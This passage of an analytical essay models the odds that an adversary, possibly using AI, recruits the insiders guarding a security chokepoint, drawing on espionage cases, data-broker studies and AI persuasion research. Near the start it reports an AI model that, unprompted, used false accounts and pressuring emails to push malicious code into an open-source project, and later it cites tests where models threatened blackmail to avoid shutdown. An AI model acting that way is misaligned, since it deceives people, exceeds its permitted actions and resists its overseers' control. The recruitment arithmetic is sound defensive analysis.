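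Levy and colleagues also describe a real attempt. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used one false account to submit the code and another to endorse it, and it sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve it. Nobody had prompted the model to do this, and the attempt failed because people were vigilant.

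The incident is good evidence that an AI will try to get past a human gatekeeper with false identities, but poor evidence that the attempt will succeed. The AI also used several identities on one person, whereas a chokepoint would require it to win over several people. The incident also suggests that exposure can harm an adversary even when it has no officer to arrest. The Institute later built a test for this behaviour and found a similar tendency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

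Nobody seems to have argued that an AI, or a state equipped with one, could safely approach every controller of a chokepoint. Making that claim requires combining SCSP's discussion of hundreds of parallel conversations with what AI-risk writers say about willing helpers. The claim could still be true, and the case for a lasting limit also has to reason from single targets to groups.

### Where the two views part

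The two views disagree on matters that evidence could settle:

- Prediction. Can personal data show whether a particular vetted person would agree to a serious crime, or would at least keep quiet?
- Reporting. How many of the people whom a recruiter approaches tell somebody, and how early? If staff ignore everything short of an explicit request, a recruiter can do most of his work in safety. If even a few report vague messages from strangers, hundreds of parallel conversations will produce a steady supply of reports.
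- Cost to the sender. Does a report lose him one false account, or does it lead investigators to his other conversations and put the remaining controllers on their guard?
- Success with several people at once. Have recruiters ever won over a number of insiders in the same organisation, and did they approach each one from outside or rely on the first to bring in the rest?

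## How the odds change with the number of people needed

To see what changes when an adversary needs two people, or five, it helps to put numbers on the three outcomes of a pitch.

### A simple model

Suppose that each person the adversary approaches independently accepts with probability *a*, reports him with probability *r*, or refuses and keeps quiet. An adversary who needs all *n* controllers then succeeds with probability *a*ⁿ. If he asks them all at once, the chance that at least one reports him is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, because (1 − *r*)ⁿ is the chance that none of them does.

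These values are illustrative, not estimates of how real staff behave. An unassessed target, whom the adversary knows only as a name on a roster, has a 5 percent chance of accepting and a 30 percent chance of reporting the approach. A well-assessed target, whom the adversary has studied and found promising, has a 50 percent chance of accepting and a 10 percent chance of reporting it.

| Targets | Controllers needed | All accept | At least one report, asking all at once | A report, asking one at a time |
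|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassessed | 2 | 0.25% | 51% | 32% |
| Unassessed | 5 | 0.00003% | 83% | 32% |
| Well assessed | 2 | 25% | 19% | 15% |
| Well assessed | 5 | 3.1% | 41% | 19% |

A two-person control looks fairly weak against an adversary who has assessed both targets well. Each target has an even chance of agreeing, so he succeeds one time in four. If he needs five such people, he fails 97 percent of the time. With five unassessed targets, his chance of success is about one in three million.

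The reporting rate *r* does not appear in *a*ⁿ because, when the adversary needs everyone, a silent refusal blocks him just as surely as a report does. Reports determine how much a failed attempt harms him and whether he can safely try again elsewhere. A false identity reduces that harm but does not improve his chance of success at any one chokepoint.

An adversary who fails at one facility may be able to try another. If three facilities would each serve his purpose and he had assessed the two controllers at each one well, he would have a 58 percent chance of opening at least one. If he had not assessed the controllers, he would need 277 facilities for an even chance, and trying them all would produce about 87 reports, even if he asked one person at a time. Few adversaries have 277 facilities to choose from, and the early reports would alert the later ones.

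### Asking one person at a time

The last column of the table is for an adversary who approaches people one at a time and stops at the first refusal. He always makes the first approach. He makes the second only if the first person accepts, which has probability *a*, and the third only if the first two both accept, which has probability *a*². On average he therefore makes 1 + *a* + *a*² + ... + *a*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *a*ⁿ)/(1 − *a*) approaches. Each approach has a chance *r* of being reported, and a report ends the sequence, so the chance of a report is *r*(1 − *a*ⁿ)/(1 − *a*).

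With five well-assessed targets, the adversary makes just under two approaches on average, and the chance of a report falls from 41 percent to 19 percent. His chance of success is still 3.1 percent, so a report is about six times as likely as success.

A recruiter has the most to lose at the final pitch, but he reaches the fifth person only 6 percent of the time. Slightly more than half of all reports come from the first person he asks, when he has no recruits to lose.

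Some apparent acceptances may also be false. In the worst case for the recruiter, everyone who reports him first pretends to agree. A well-assessed target would then appear to accept 60 percent of the time, and one in six of those acceptances would be false. If all five targets appeared to agree, the chance that all five meant it would be 40 percent. Most people who report an approach probably never pretend to agree, so the actual chance would be higher, but even a few who did would make a group of recruits hard to trust.

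### Named people or anyone willing

Suppose any two of 40 employees would be enough. If the adversary asks all 40 without assessing them first, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least two accept. He should also expect about twelve reports, and the chance that nobody reports him is under one in a million.

He does better by asking one person at a time until he has two recruits or somebody reports him. He can now move on to the next name after a silent refusal, so he succeeds if two people accept before anyone reports him. The chance that an acceptance comes before a report is *a*/(*a* + *r*), or one in seven for unassessed targets. He needs this to happen twice, which gives him a chance of about 2 percent. With a good supply of well-assessed targets, the same calculation gives 69 percent, compared with 25 percent when he needs two particular people.

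The more people an adversary must approach, the less reporting a facility needs to detect the attempt. The adversary has a better than even chance that nobody reports only if the reporting rate is below 29 percent for two approaches, 13 percent for five and 1.7 percent for 40. A facility where one person in ten reports would almost certainly learn of an attempt to approach 40 employees, but would miss an attempt to approach two about four times in five.

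Assessment mostly finds willing people and does much less to make people willing, so the table's apparent hundredfold increase in the odds of recruiting a pair of controllers is misleading when the adversary can't choose the pair. Suppose one employee in ten would accept half the time and the others never would, which keeps the average at 5 percent, and the adversary can tell perfectly who is who. If any two of 40 employees will do, he can expect to find four receptive people, and asking them in turn gives him a 57 percent chance of recruiting two before anybody reports him.

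If the adversary needs two named operators, both will be receptive only one time in a hundred, and both will then accept one time in four. His overall chance of recruiting both is 0.25 percent, the same as without assessment. All he gains from assessment is knowing not to try in the other 99 cases.

A patient recruiter might do better than this, because Douglas London used his months with Bilal to win him over as well as to judge him. The argument therefore depends on how well an adversary can persuade someone who would otherwise refuse, which is separate from how well he can predict the refusal.

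### When colleagues are alike

The model's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Engineers face the same difficulty when they add a spare part to a machine. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) reports that some managers believe a spare halves the chance of failure. That holds only if the parts fail independently, which they rarely do, since the same outside strain may act on both. Similarly, working under the same bad manager may affect both of two operators' decisions.

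Suppose that one unit in ten is disaffected, that its members accept half the time, and that nobody in the other units accepts. The average employee still accepts 5 percent of the time. But two operators from the same unit both accept 2.5 percent of the time, ten times as often as if their decisions were independent. Five operators from the same unit all accept about one time in 300, compared with one in three million if their decisions were independent.

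Extra approvals also add less protection when colleagues are alike. If people decide independently, adding a third keyholder cuts the adversary's chance of recruiting a group he hasn't assessed to a twentieth. If all three come from the same unit, the third only halves his chance, because once two have accepted, he knows the unit is disaffected. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. How much protection the third man adds must depend partly on whether he comes from the same unit as the other two.

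Bunn was replying to Scott Sagan, who had argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may make a nuclear site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, uses an aircraft to explain part of Sagan's reasoning. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Bunn accepted this, but pointed out that a small force may not have enough people to operate a two-person rule.

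Adding people who can approve access at a chokepoint helps the adversary by giving him more people he could use. If any two people on the roster can open the control, enlarging the roster from ten people to 40 raises the chance that at least two would accept from 9 percent to 60 percent. Requiring a third approval lowers his chance, though perhaps not by much.

Reporting can also cluster by facility, and this may matter even more. Suppose that nobody ever reports at half of all facilities, while people report 60 percent of the time at the other half. The average is still 30 percent. But an adversary who asked all 40 employees at a randomly chosen facility would have about a 30 percent chance of gaining at least two recruits without a single report, compared with less than one in a million under the independent model. So a security manager can learn very little about his own site from a good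 average reporting rate across an industry.

Published work sometimes leaves out collusion. *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) examines the rule that no pilot may be alone in the cockpit, which some German airlines have dropped. Under the rule, the door stays open longer while one person leaves and another enters, which gives a terrorist more time to get in. The paper weighs that danger against the danger of a rogue pilot, and it assumes there is zero chance that a rogue pilot does harm while someone else is in the cockpit. That may be reasonable in an aircraft, where nobody is trying to corrupt the second person as well, but at a chokepoint the same assumption would exclude the very threat being assessed.

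Bunn also gives a good reason to be wary of models like this one. In one of Sagan's examples, each added guard *subtracts* 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, and the force becomes useless at six. Bunn changed only that step, having each added guard *multiply* the others' effectiveness by 0.85, and the force no longer became useless at six. Neither had public data to show which version was closer to the truth.

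### Random pairing

If willing insiders tend to be in the same unit, an organisation can pair people from different units. For example, if exactly one of a facility's ten units is disaffected, two operators from different units can never both be willing. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Safeguards against insider collusion*, a guide for nuclear fuel plants, describes restricting staff by area, function, team, time and operation to prevent collusion.

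Rotating the duty, as NIST suggests, makes the adversary's task harder still if the pairs are chosen at random. Suppose he has recruited ten of the 40 staff. There are 780 possible pairs, and both people are his recruits in only 45 of them, or 5.8 percent. He would need 29 recruits to have at least an even chance of controlling both people on a given shift.

Recruiting even ten would be difficult. If all 40 employees were as receptive as the well-assessed targets in the table, he would have about a 16 percent chance of recruiting ten before anybody reported him. He would also have to coordinate them. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a trade-off that criminal groups face, in which members cooperate better when information spreads widely among them, but the group becomes more vulnerable to the police.

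Random pairing gives much less protection against an adversary who can wait. If he has ten recruits and a new pair is drawn every day, a pair made up of two recruits will more likely than not come up within twelve days. With two recruits, the wait would average 780 days, or a little over two years. The method therefore works best when he needs the control open on a particular date, or when his recruits are unlikely to stay loyal to him for long. It also works only if nobody can predict the draw. If a manager publishes the roster a month ahead, the adversary has a month to try to recruit the two people named for the day he wants.

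### Recruits who change their minds

In the model so far, acceptance is permanent. Suppose instead that each recruit has a 1 percent chance of confessing each month. Over a year, the chance that at least one recruit confesses is 21 percent with two recruits and 45 percent with five.

Asking people one at a time has a serious drawback, because the early recruits have longer to confess. If each of five recruitments takes six months, the first recruit must keep the secret for two years while the recruiter approaches the other four. Even if all five accept, there is a 45 percent chance that somebody confesses before the last one accepts. That reduces the recruiter's overall chance of success from 3.1 percent to 1.7 percent.

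Five centuries ago, Machiavelli advised plotters to tell their accomplices nothing until the moment of action, so that they would have no time to inform (*Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, Standard Ebooks). If a plotter had to confide earlier, Machiavelli said, he should tell only one person and put nothing in writing, so that he could deny a lone accuser's word. Machiavelli thought a secret was bound to come out once more than three or four people knew it. He admitted that the plot against the Medici in Florence was an exception, because it stayed undiscovered until the attack even though more than fifty people knew of it.

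His examples of last-minute recruitment rely on force. One leader had his slaves lock the doors, then told his friends that he would hand them to the tyrant unless they swore to act at once. An outsider who contacts insiders by computer can't lock them in a room.

An adversary who used software to pitch everyone on the same day would follow Machiavelli's advice more closely than a single case officer could. But he could not stop after a refusal, and for five well-assessed targets the risk of being reported would go back up to 41 percent. An adversary who fears exposure would probably still go slowly. One who has nothing to lose from exposure would do better to ask everyone at once, though all five would still accept only 3.1 percent of the time.

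### Estimates from exposed conspiracies

The 1 percent monthly figure is invented, and one estimated from real cases would be better. The best-known attempt at such an estimate is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by Grimes, a physicist who wanted to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret.

Grimes gives each conspirator the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year. The chance that at least one of *N* people exposes it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for the chance of at least one report. He treats this as a yearly rate of exposure, φ, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φt).

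To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it was exposed. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure.

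There are good reasons not to apply these rates to recruited insiders. Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that Grimes had no conspiracies of 10 or 20 people in his sample, and a chokepoint plan would usually involve fewer people than that. If the rates did apply, confession would hardly matter, because even at the FBI rate, five people would have about a 0.12 percent chance of exposing their secret in a year.

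Grimes also counted far too many conspirators. For PRISM he deliberately used the agency's entire workforce of 30,000, because a larger number lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks. His FBI figure of 500 is the size of the forensic staff, although only 28 people worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 raises the estimate about eighteenfold, to about 0.4 percent per person per year. His sample also can't include secrets that never came out, which makes the estimate too high, and nobody can say which error is larger.

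The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises a more basic objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), where he takes up M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, and the men who exposed the other two secrets were employees who came across something they thought was wrong. So Grimes's rate is weak evidence of how often guilty people confess. It suggests that the adversary should worry about honest colleagues he never approached, and the model here leaves them out.

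The formula also has technical faults. Robbins noticed that in some of Grimes's graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation for groups that change in size but kept his conclusions, which assumed a constant number of people.

Another fault affects only very large groups. Because φ can never exceed 1, exposure takes at least about three units of time to become 95 percent likely, however many people know. With years as the unit, Grimes found that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years before reaching that risk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses nearly the same leak rate but counts in weeks, and there about 887,000 such employees reach the same risk in 45 weeks. Nearly all of that difference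 comes from the choice of unit.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but the allegation had little effect until Snowden produced documents seven years later. Security offices can also ignore reports, which the model can account for by multiplying *r* by the share of reports that somebody acts on. If that share is one half, an adversary who approaches five well-assessed controllers at once sets off an effective warning 23 percent of the time instead of 41 percent.

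## Whether personal data can identify and persuade the willing

An adversary who could tell from personal data which operators were willing would avoid most of the danger of asking. The best public evidence on the traits of willing people comes from caught spies, who have been few and have had little in common.

### Who has spied

In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. The Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security the next year, and the centre has kept a database of American spies ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Coders used press reports, books and other open sources to record each person's background, job, methods and apparent motives. Most of the people in the database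 were convicted, but it also includes some who defected, died or struck a plea bargain, provided there was clear evidence against them.

| Began spying | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by a foreign service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruited by family or a friend | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Under 30 at the start | 38% | 55% | 16% |
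| Money, as a share of all motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties, as a share of all motives | 17% | 14% | 22% |

In all, 120 people volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 by foreign services and 30 by friends or relatives. Volunteers are the majority here too, though by a much smaller margin than in Gerecht's account of the CIA's Soviet sources.

*Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's older count of cases up to 1998, lists only 29 people recruited by a foreign service, compared with Herbig's 57. It also lists 87 volunteers and 24 people recruited by family or friends. Recent recruiting can't explain all of the difference, because 41 of Herbig's 57 began before 1990. At least a dozen of those 41 must have come to light after Fischer's count or changed category since.

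Recruits probably take longer to catch than volunteers. According to Fischer, investigators stopped almost 40 percent of volunteers before they had passed anything, but only 7 percent of recruits. An earlier edition of the Defense Department study, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that all but one of the people recruited by a foreign service had passed information. So a list of known spies probably overrepresents volunteers. It also leaves out everyone who refused, so we can't tell from the database whether those 57 successes took a hundred pitches or ten thousand.

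Known spies are very rare among people with clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff counted the spies active in each year and found a peak of 35 in 1985, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances, or about one in 120,000. If there were nine undetected spies for each known one, the share would be one in 12,000. The true shares are a little lower, since about a quarter of known spies had no clearance when they began. More people would presumably agree to spy if asked, because most cleared staff never hear from a recruiter, but nobody knows how many more.

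Wider definitions give larger totals. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019 by including those who targeted private organisations as well as the government.

The typical spy has also changed. A profile built from 1980s cases would have described young servicemen who wanted money. Among spies who began after 1989, half were 40 or older, money mattered less, and more were loyal to another country or cause.

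Of the 150 spies in the 2002 study, 80 percent had shown at least one of the warning signs that clearance officials look for, and 39 percent had debts that made them willing to sell secrets. But Herbig and Wiskoff could not find out how common the same problems were among loyal colleagues, and they concluded that such factors "cannot by themselves predict espionage".

Timing makes prediction harder still, because very few people seek a clearance intending to spy. About a quarter of the 150 spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before they began spying. A file compiled when they were hired would not include that crisis. In 2002 the Defense Department was already developing a system to check cleared employees' credit, criminal and travel records continuously, and an adversary would need similarly current data.

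Even investigators with legal access to a person's finances and colleagues have missed people who were already spying. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, began selling secrets in 1975 and kept his Top Secret clearance after a review in 1978. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reviews while working for the Soviets and East Germans. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that clearance reviews were never designed to catch spies. Still, if reviewers with that access could miss a man who had been selling secrets for three years, an outsider with purchased data will probably struggle to recognise someone who would sell them but has not yet thought of it.

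### Why a good test would usually be wrong

Suppose one cleared person in 1,000 would accept a pitch, and an adversary has a test that flags 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 cleared staff, the test would flag 90 of the 100 who would accept and 4,995 of the 99,900 who would not. Only about 1.8 percent of the 5,085 people flagged would accept.

The test could still help a service that wanted one source from anywhere in a large workforce and could survive about 55 failed pitches for each success, because a flagged person is 18 times as likely to accept as the average employee. At a two-person control, the test would flag both operators only about one time in 390. If it did flag both, and their decisions were independent, the chance that both would accept is about one in 3,200.

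A flagged person would be more likely than not to accept only if the test wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,100 unwilling people, and no known test of character comes close to that.

The result depends heavily on the share of people who would accept, which is a guess. If that share were one in 20, the rate used for unassessed targets in the model of the two-person control, 49 percent of the people flagged by the same test would accept. If it were one in 10,000, only about 0.2 percent of them would.

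Real warning signs are also much weaker than this imaginary test. Herbig reports that a third of the 209 spies had trouble with debt. If one loyal employee in ten had similar trouble, which is another guess, learning of a person's debt trouble would raise the estimated chance that he would accept from one in 1,000 to about one in 300. A recruiter who looked only at debtors would also miss two-thirds of the people who would have accepted.

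### Conversation, deception and pressure

Defenders of data-driven recruitment can reasonably reply that an adversary doesn't have to stop at the file. A flag from the imaginary test multiplies the odds that a person is willing by 18, because the test flags willing people 18 times as often as unwilling ones. If a few weeks of conversation were equally informative and told the adversary something new, the odds would rise by another factor of 18, and the chance that the person would accept would go from 1.8 percent to 24 percent. A third round would take it to 85 percent. Douglas London's evenings with Bilal worked in much this way, with each small test adding to the last.

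The calculation holds only if each round adds new information. An operator's online complaints about money add nothing if the adversary has already seen his credit record. Repetition also fails against a loyal employee who is pretending to cooperate on behalf of investigators, because he will give an encouraging answer every time, and the third round will make the adversary more confident without adding information.

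A second reply is that an insider's willingness can develop during recruitment. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for Chinese intelligence, met a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retirement and hoped for a lucrative consulting job. Kuo told him he was starting a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. He asked first for unclassified reports, then for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan.

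Kuo had earlier drawn in a retired Air Force officer, James Fondren, by paying him $800 to $1,500 apiece for opinion papers on Asia. Fondren later returned to government work, and his papers began to include classified material.

These cases are a problem for the base-rate argument. A test for willingness to spy for China might well have cleared Bergersen, who never agreed to do so. He did know he was breaking the law, and the FBI recorded him worrying about going to jail. But surely many more people would show a document to a generous friend and future employer than would knowingly serve a hostile state.

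It is less clear that the method would work on a controller. Kuo used it in person, over dinners and holidays, which software can't share with a target. His cover story also explained why he wanted reports, because consultants do collect them. It is hard to think of an innocent-sounding business reason for an operator to misuse a critical control, so the adversary would at some point have to deceive the operator about what the action would do.

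Coercion has a poor record as a way of recruiting spies. In Herbig's figures, it was the sole or main motive for five of the spies who began before 1980 and for none of those who began later. Fischer lists it as one of the motives for six of 30 people recruited by foreign services. The database includes Svetlana Tumanova, who, according to the US Army, spied in West Germany because the KGB threatened her family in the Soviet Union. That threat depended on the KGB being able to reach her relatives, which personal data alone would not have made possible.

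Stolen secrets could still make blackmail easier, and an AI model might attempt it. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to keep him from shutting them down.

### What adversaries already hold

The largest known theft of clearance files came to light in 2015. Hackers had taken data on 21.5 million current and former officials, spouses and job applicants from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, along with 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Some of the files came from background investigations, which can cover a person's mental health, sexual history and relatives abroad. The Christian Science Monitor's *5.6 million fingerprints stolen in OPM hack* says the theft was expected to give Chinese intelligence "a huge leg up in recruiting informants". According to ClearanceJobs,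 the US government did not publicly blame China until 2018, and Chinese officials denied it.

The clearest account of how China may have used the files is about exposing undercover officers rather than recruiting insiders. According to three former officials in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, Chinese intelligence began identifying undercover CIA officers arriving in African and European countries in about 2013, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. US officials believed that Chinese analysts had combined the stolen personnel files with travel records and other data. One way this could work, according to PBS, is that a supposed diplomat whose name is missing from the OPM files may really work for another agency.

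If the officials are right, this was impressive analysis. But the Chinese analysts were trying to discover where somebody worked, and employment leaves traces in payrolls, postings and flights. Records are much less likely to show whether a person would betray their employer.

The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Foreign Policy reports that US officials noticed more attempts to recruit Chinese American translators who worked for US intelligence agencies when the translators visited family in China, and wondered whether the theft was connected. It also reports that Chinese and Russian operatives approached the spouses of officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to entrap an official's wife while she was accompanying her children on a school trip. The anonymous officials who described these attempts suspected a connection, but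 the article identifies nobody whom China recruited by using the files, and there seems to be no public case of it. That isn't strong evidence that it never happened, since a recruit would seldom know how the intelligence service had chosen him.

The OPM files are now more than a decade old, so an operator who joined in 2020 may not be in them. Newer thefts fill some of the gap. In September 2026, news emerged that hackers had stolen data on thousands of FBI employees. *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the victims include new hires and people in sensitive roles. The files also reveal which analysts work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An adversary doesn't always have to steal such details, because people post their own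 job histories on professional networking sites. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of these sites, according to AEI's *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026).

Personal data helps an adversary most at the start of the recruitment cycle. To get past a particular control, he must first learn who operates it, and he may find this in a stolen staff list. Security managers therefore have reason to protect staff lists.

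Commercial data reveals more about people's private lives. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long Duke University study funded by the US Military Academy. The team searched 533 data brokers' websites, contacted 12 brokers and bought from three. Each person's record cost between 12 and 32 cents. Depending on the purchase, it included a name, a home address and details such as net worth, credit rating, religion, health conditions, children's ages or an interest in gambling.

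For some of the purchases, the team used an .asia domain name and email address and a Singaporean IP address, as a buyer abroad might. One broker sold it records on 5,048 service members and veterans in places including Fort Bragg and Quantico for 25 cents each, or about $1,260. Another said it would have to verify the buyer's identity unless the team paid by wire transfer, which it did. Two brokers refused to sell because the buyer had no website and was not a verified company. Sherman told The Record the study was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign service could do, since Russian intelligence could lie, set up front companies or hack the brokers.

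US law has tightened since then. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk sales to a slightly longer list of countries, and it covers any quantity of data marketed as relating to government staff. Both measures should stop those countries from buying the data openly, but they will do less against a front company in a third country if brokers check their customers as loosely as they did in the Duke study.

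Adversaries also have better tools for sorting the data they collect. In *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters. Using the same tools to choose people for a pitch would go a step beyond the computer intrusion he describes. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language model can use personal data to identify the people who would accept a pitch.

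### Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

Researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than prediction. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some of the human and GPT-4 debaters received a few facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. The odds that its opponent would end up agreeing more were 81 percent higher than with a human debater who had no such facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and could have been due to chance.

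The largest study, however, found that using personal details made little difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it to use a particular strategy raised the effect by up to 27 percent. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. *Tailored to you* (2026) explains that the study tried several ways of personalising with people's demographic details and initial opinions, including both instructing models to use the information and training them on it.

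*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) interprets the same study as showing that training affects persuasiveness far more than model size does. If so, adversaries who can't build the largest models could still obtain persuasive systems, and restricting access to personal data would do little to limit how persuasive those systems become.

Newer work has not settled whether personalising an appeal makes it more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compares personalised and generic appeals for charitable donations in two experiments. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. An adversary who relies on a broker's inaccurate records might therefore do worse than one who uses a generic appeal.

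*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting and suggests that researchers have meant different things by the word. A model can signal that a message is meant for its reader, tell him something about himself, or match its argument to whatever drives the behaviour in question. Recruiters would care most about matching. But most studies have given models only a person's opinion or demographic details, so their weak results don't rule out a larger effect from a clearance file, which also records a man's debts, illnesses and quarrels. There is little direct evidence either way. Only one of the studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested personalisation.

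### From a changed opinion to a crime

Most of these experiments measure what people say they think, usually a few minutes after a conversation. A participant who moves from 40 to 48 on a 100-point scale of agreement has lost nothing and can change his mind tomorrow. Averages also don't show how the change is distributed. If everybody moves eight points, a recruiter has gained nothing, because he needs one particular person to move nearly all the way to agreement.

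In some studies, participants do lose money if they are misled. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which about 1,200 people could earn bonuses for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They followed the model about 68 percent of the time and the human about 60 percent. The model was also better than people at misleading them, even though a wrong answer cost them money. But the bonus was small, and the participants had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong by choosing an answer, whereas a vetted operator knows that he faces prison.

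Winning someone's trust also does not reliably change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a model asked people for charitable donations while varying its emotional language and apparent personality. These changes affected how much people trusted the model and felt empathy, but did not consistently affect whether they gave. This is only modest evidence against the idea that a friendly online companion can slowly turn affection into cooperation, because the conversations were short and the companion in SCSP's paper has months.

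These experiments may understate the danger for two reasons. Many of the models in them are much weaker than those of late 2026. Recruiters also rarely ask for the whole crime at once. Kuo, for example, began with papers that anybody could read. No ethical experiment could continue such a recruitment until real staff misused a real control, so the evidence will probably always stop well short of the crime itself.

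To estimate how much difference a better persuader would make, suppose, generously, that software had the same advantage over a human recruiter that GPT-4 had over human debaters, and so raised the odds of acceptance by 81 percent. An operator with an even chance of accepting would then accept 64 percent of the time, and the chance of winning over two such operators would rise from 25 percent to about 41 percent. For two operators who each had a 5 percent chance of accepting, it would rise from 0.25 percent to about 0.8 percent, and for two who each had a chance of one in 1,000, from one in a million to about three in a million. An advantage of this size would be a serious threat if both operators were already wavering, but would make almost no practical difference otherwise.

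## Whether people report an approach, and what a report costs the sender

Some of the operators an adversary approaches will refuse, however persuasive he becomes. His safety then depends on how many of those who refuse tell someone, and on what the people they tell can do to him.

### Reports without approaches, and approaches without reports

Cleared staff do report suspicious contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees about 13,000 US contractor facilities that do classified work. Joyce (2025), in *DCSA Director*, reports that the agency received over 32,000 suspicious contact reports in a year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. Each facility therefore averages about two and a half reports a year, and one serious report every three or four years. Vergun (2025), in *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, quotes another DCSA official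 who said the same month that there were 30,000 contacts a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 were credible.

These figures can't give a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many contacts went unreported. The agency received nearly 24,000 reports in the 2021 financial year, according to HSToday. The total has since grown by about a third, perhaps because foreign services approached more people or because staff became more willing to report. The count also mixes attempts to recruit employees with attempts to obtain technology. It must also leave out a great deal, since DCSA's director said that one large contractor deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month. Over a year, that is 24 times the number of reports the agency receives from the whole industry.

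British officials have counted the approaches themselves. The University of Portsmouth (2022) reported that fake online profiles had targeted over 10,000 UK nationals in a year. In late 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said more than 20,000 people had been contacted through networking sites, according to TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets*. Neither figure shows how many of those people told anyone. We can't get a reporting rate by dividing the American reports by the British approaches, since they cover different countries, years and kinds of contact.

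One survey gives a reporting rate, but it is implausibly high. *The Rising Insider Threat* (2022), from the security software company Hitachi ID, covers 100 North American IT and security executives. Sixty-five said that criminals had asked them or their employees to help with a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Of those 65, 98 percent said that somebody had reported the request to federal law enforcement, their company or both.

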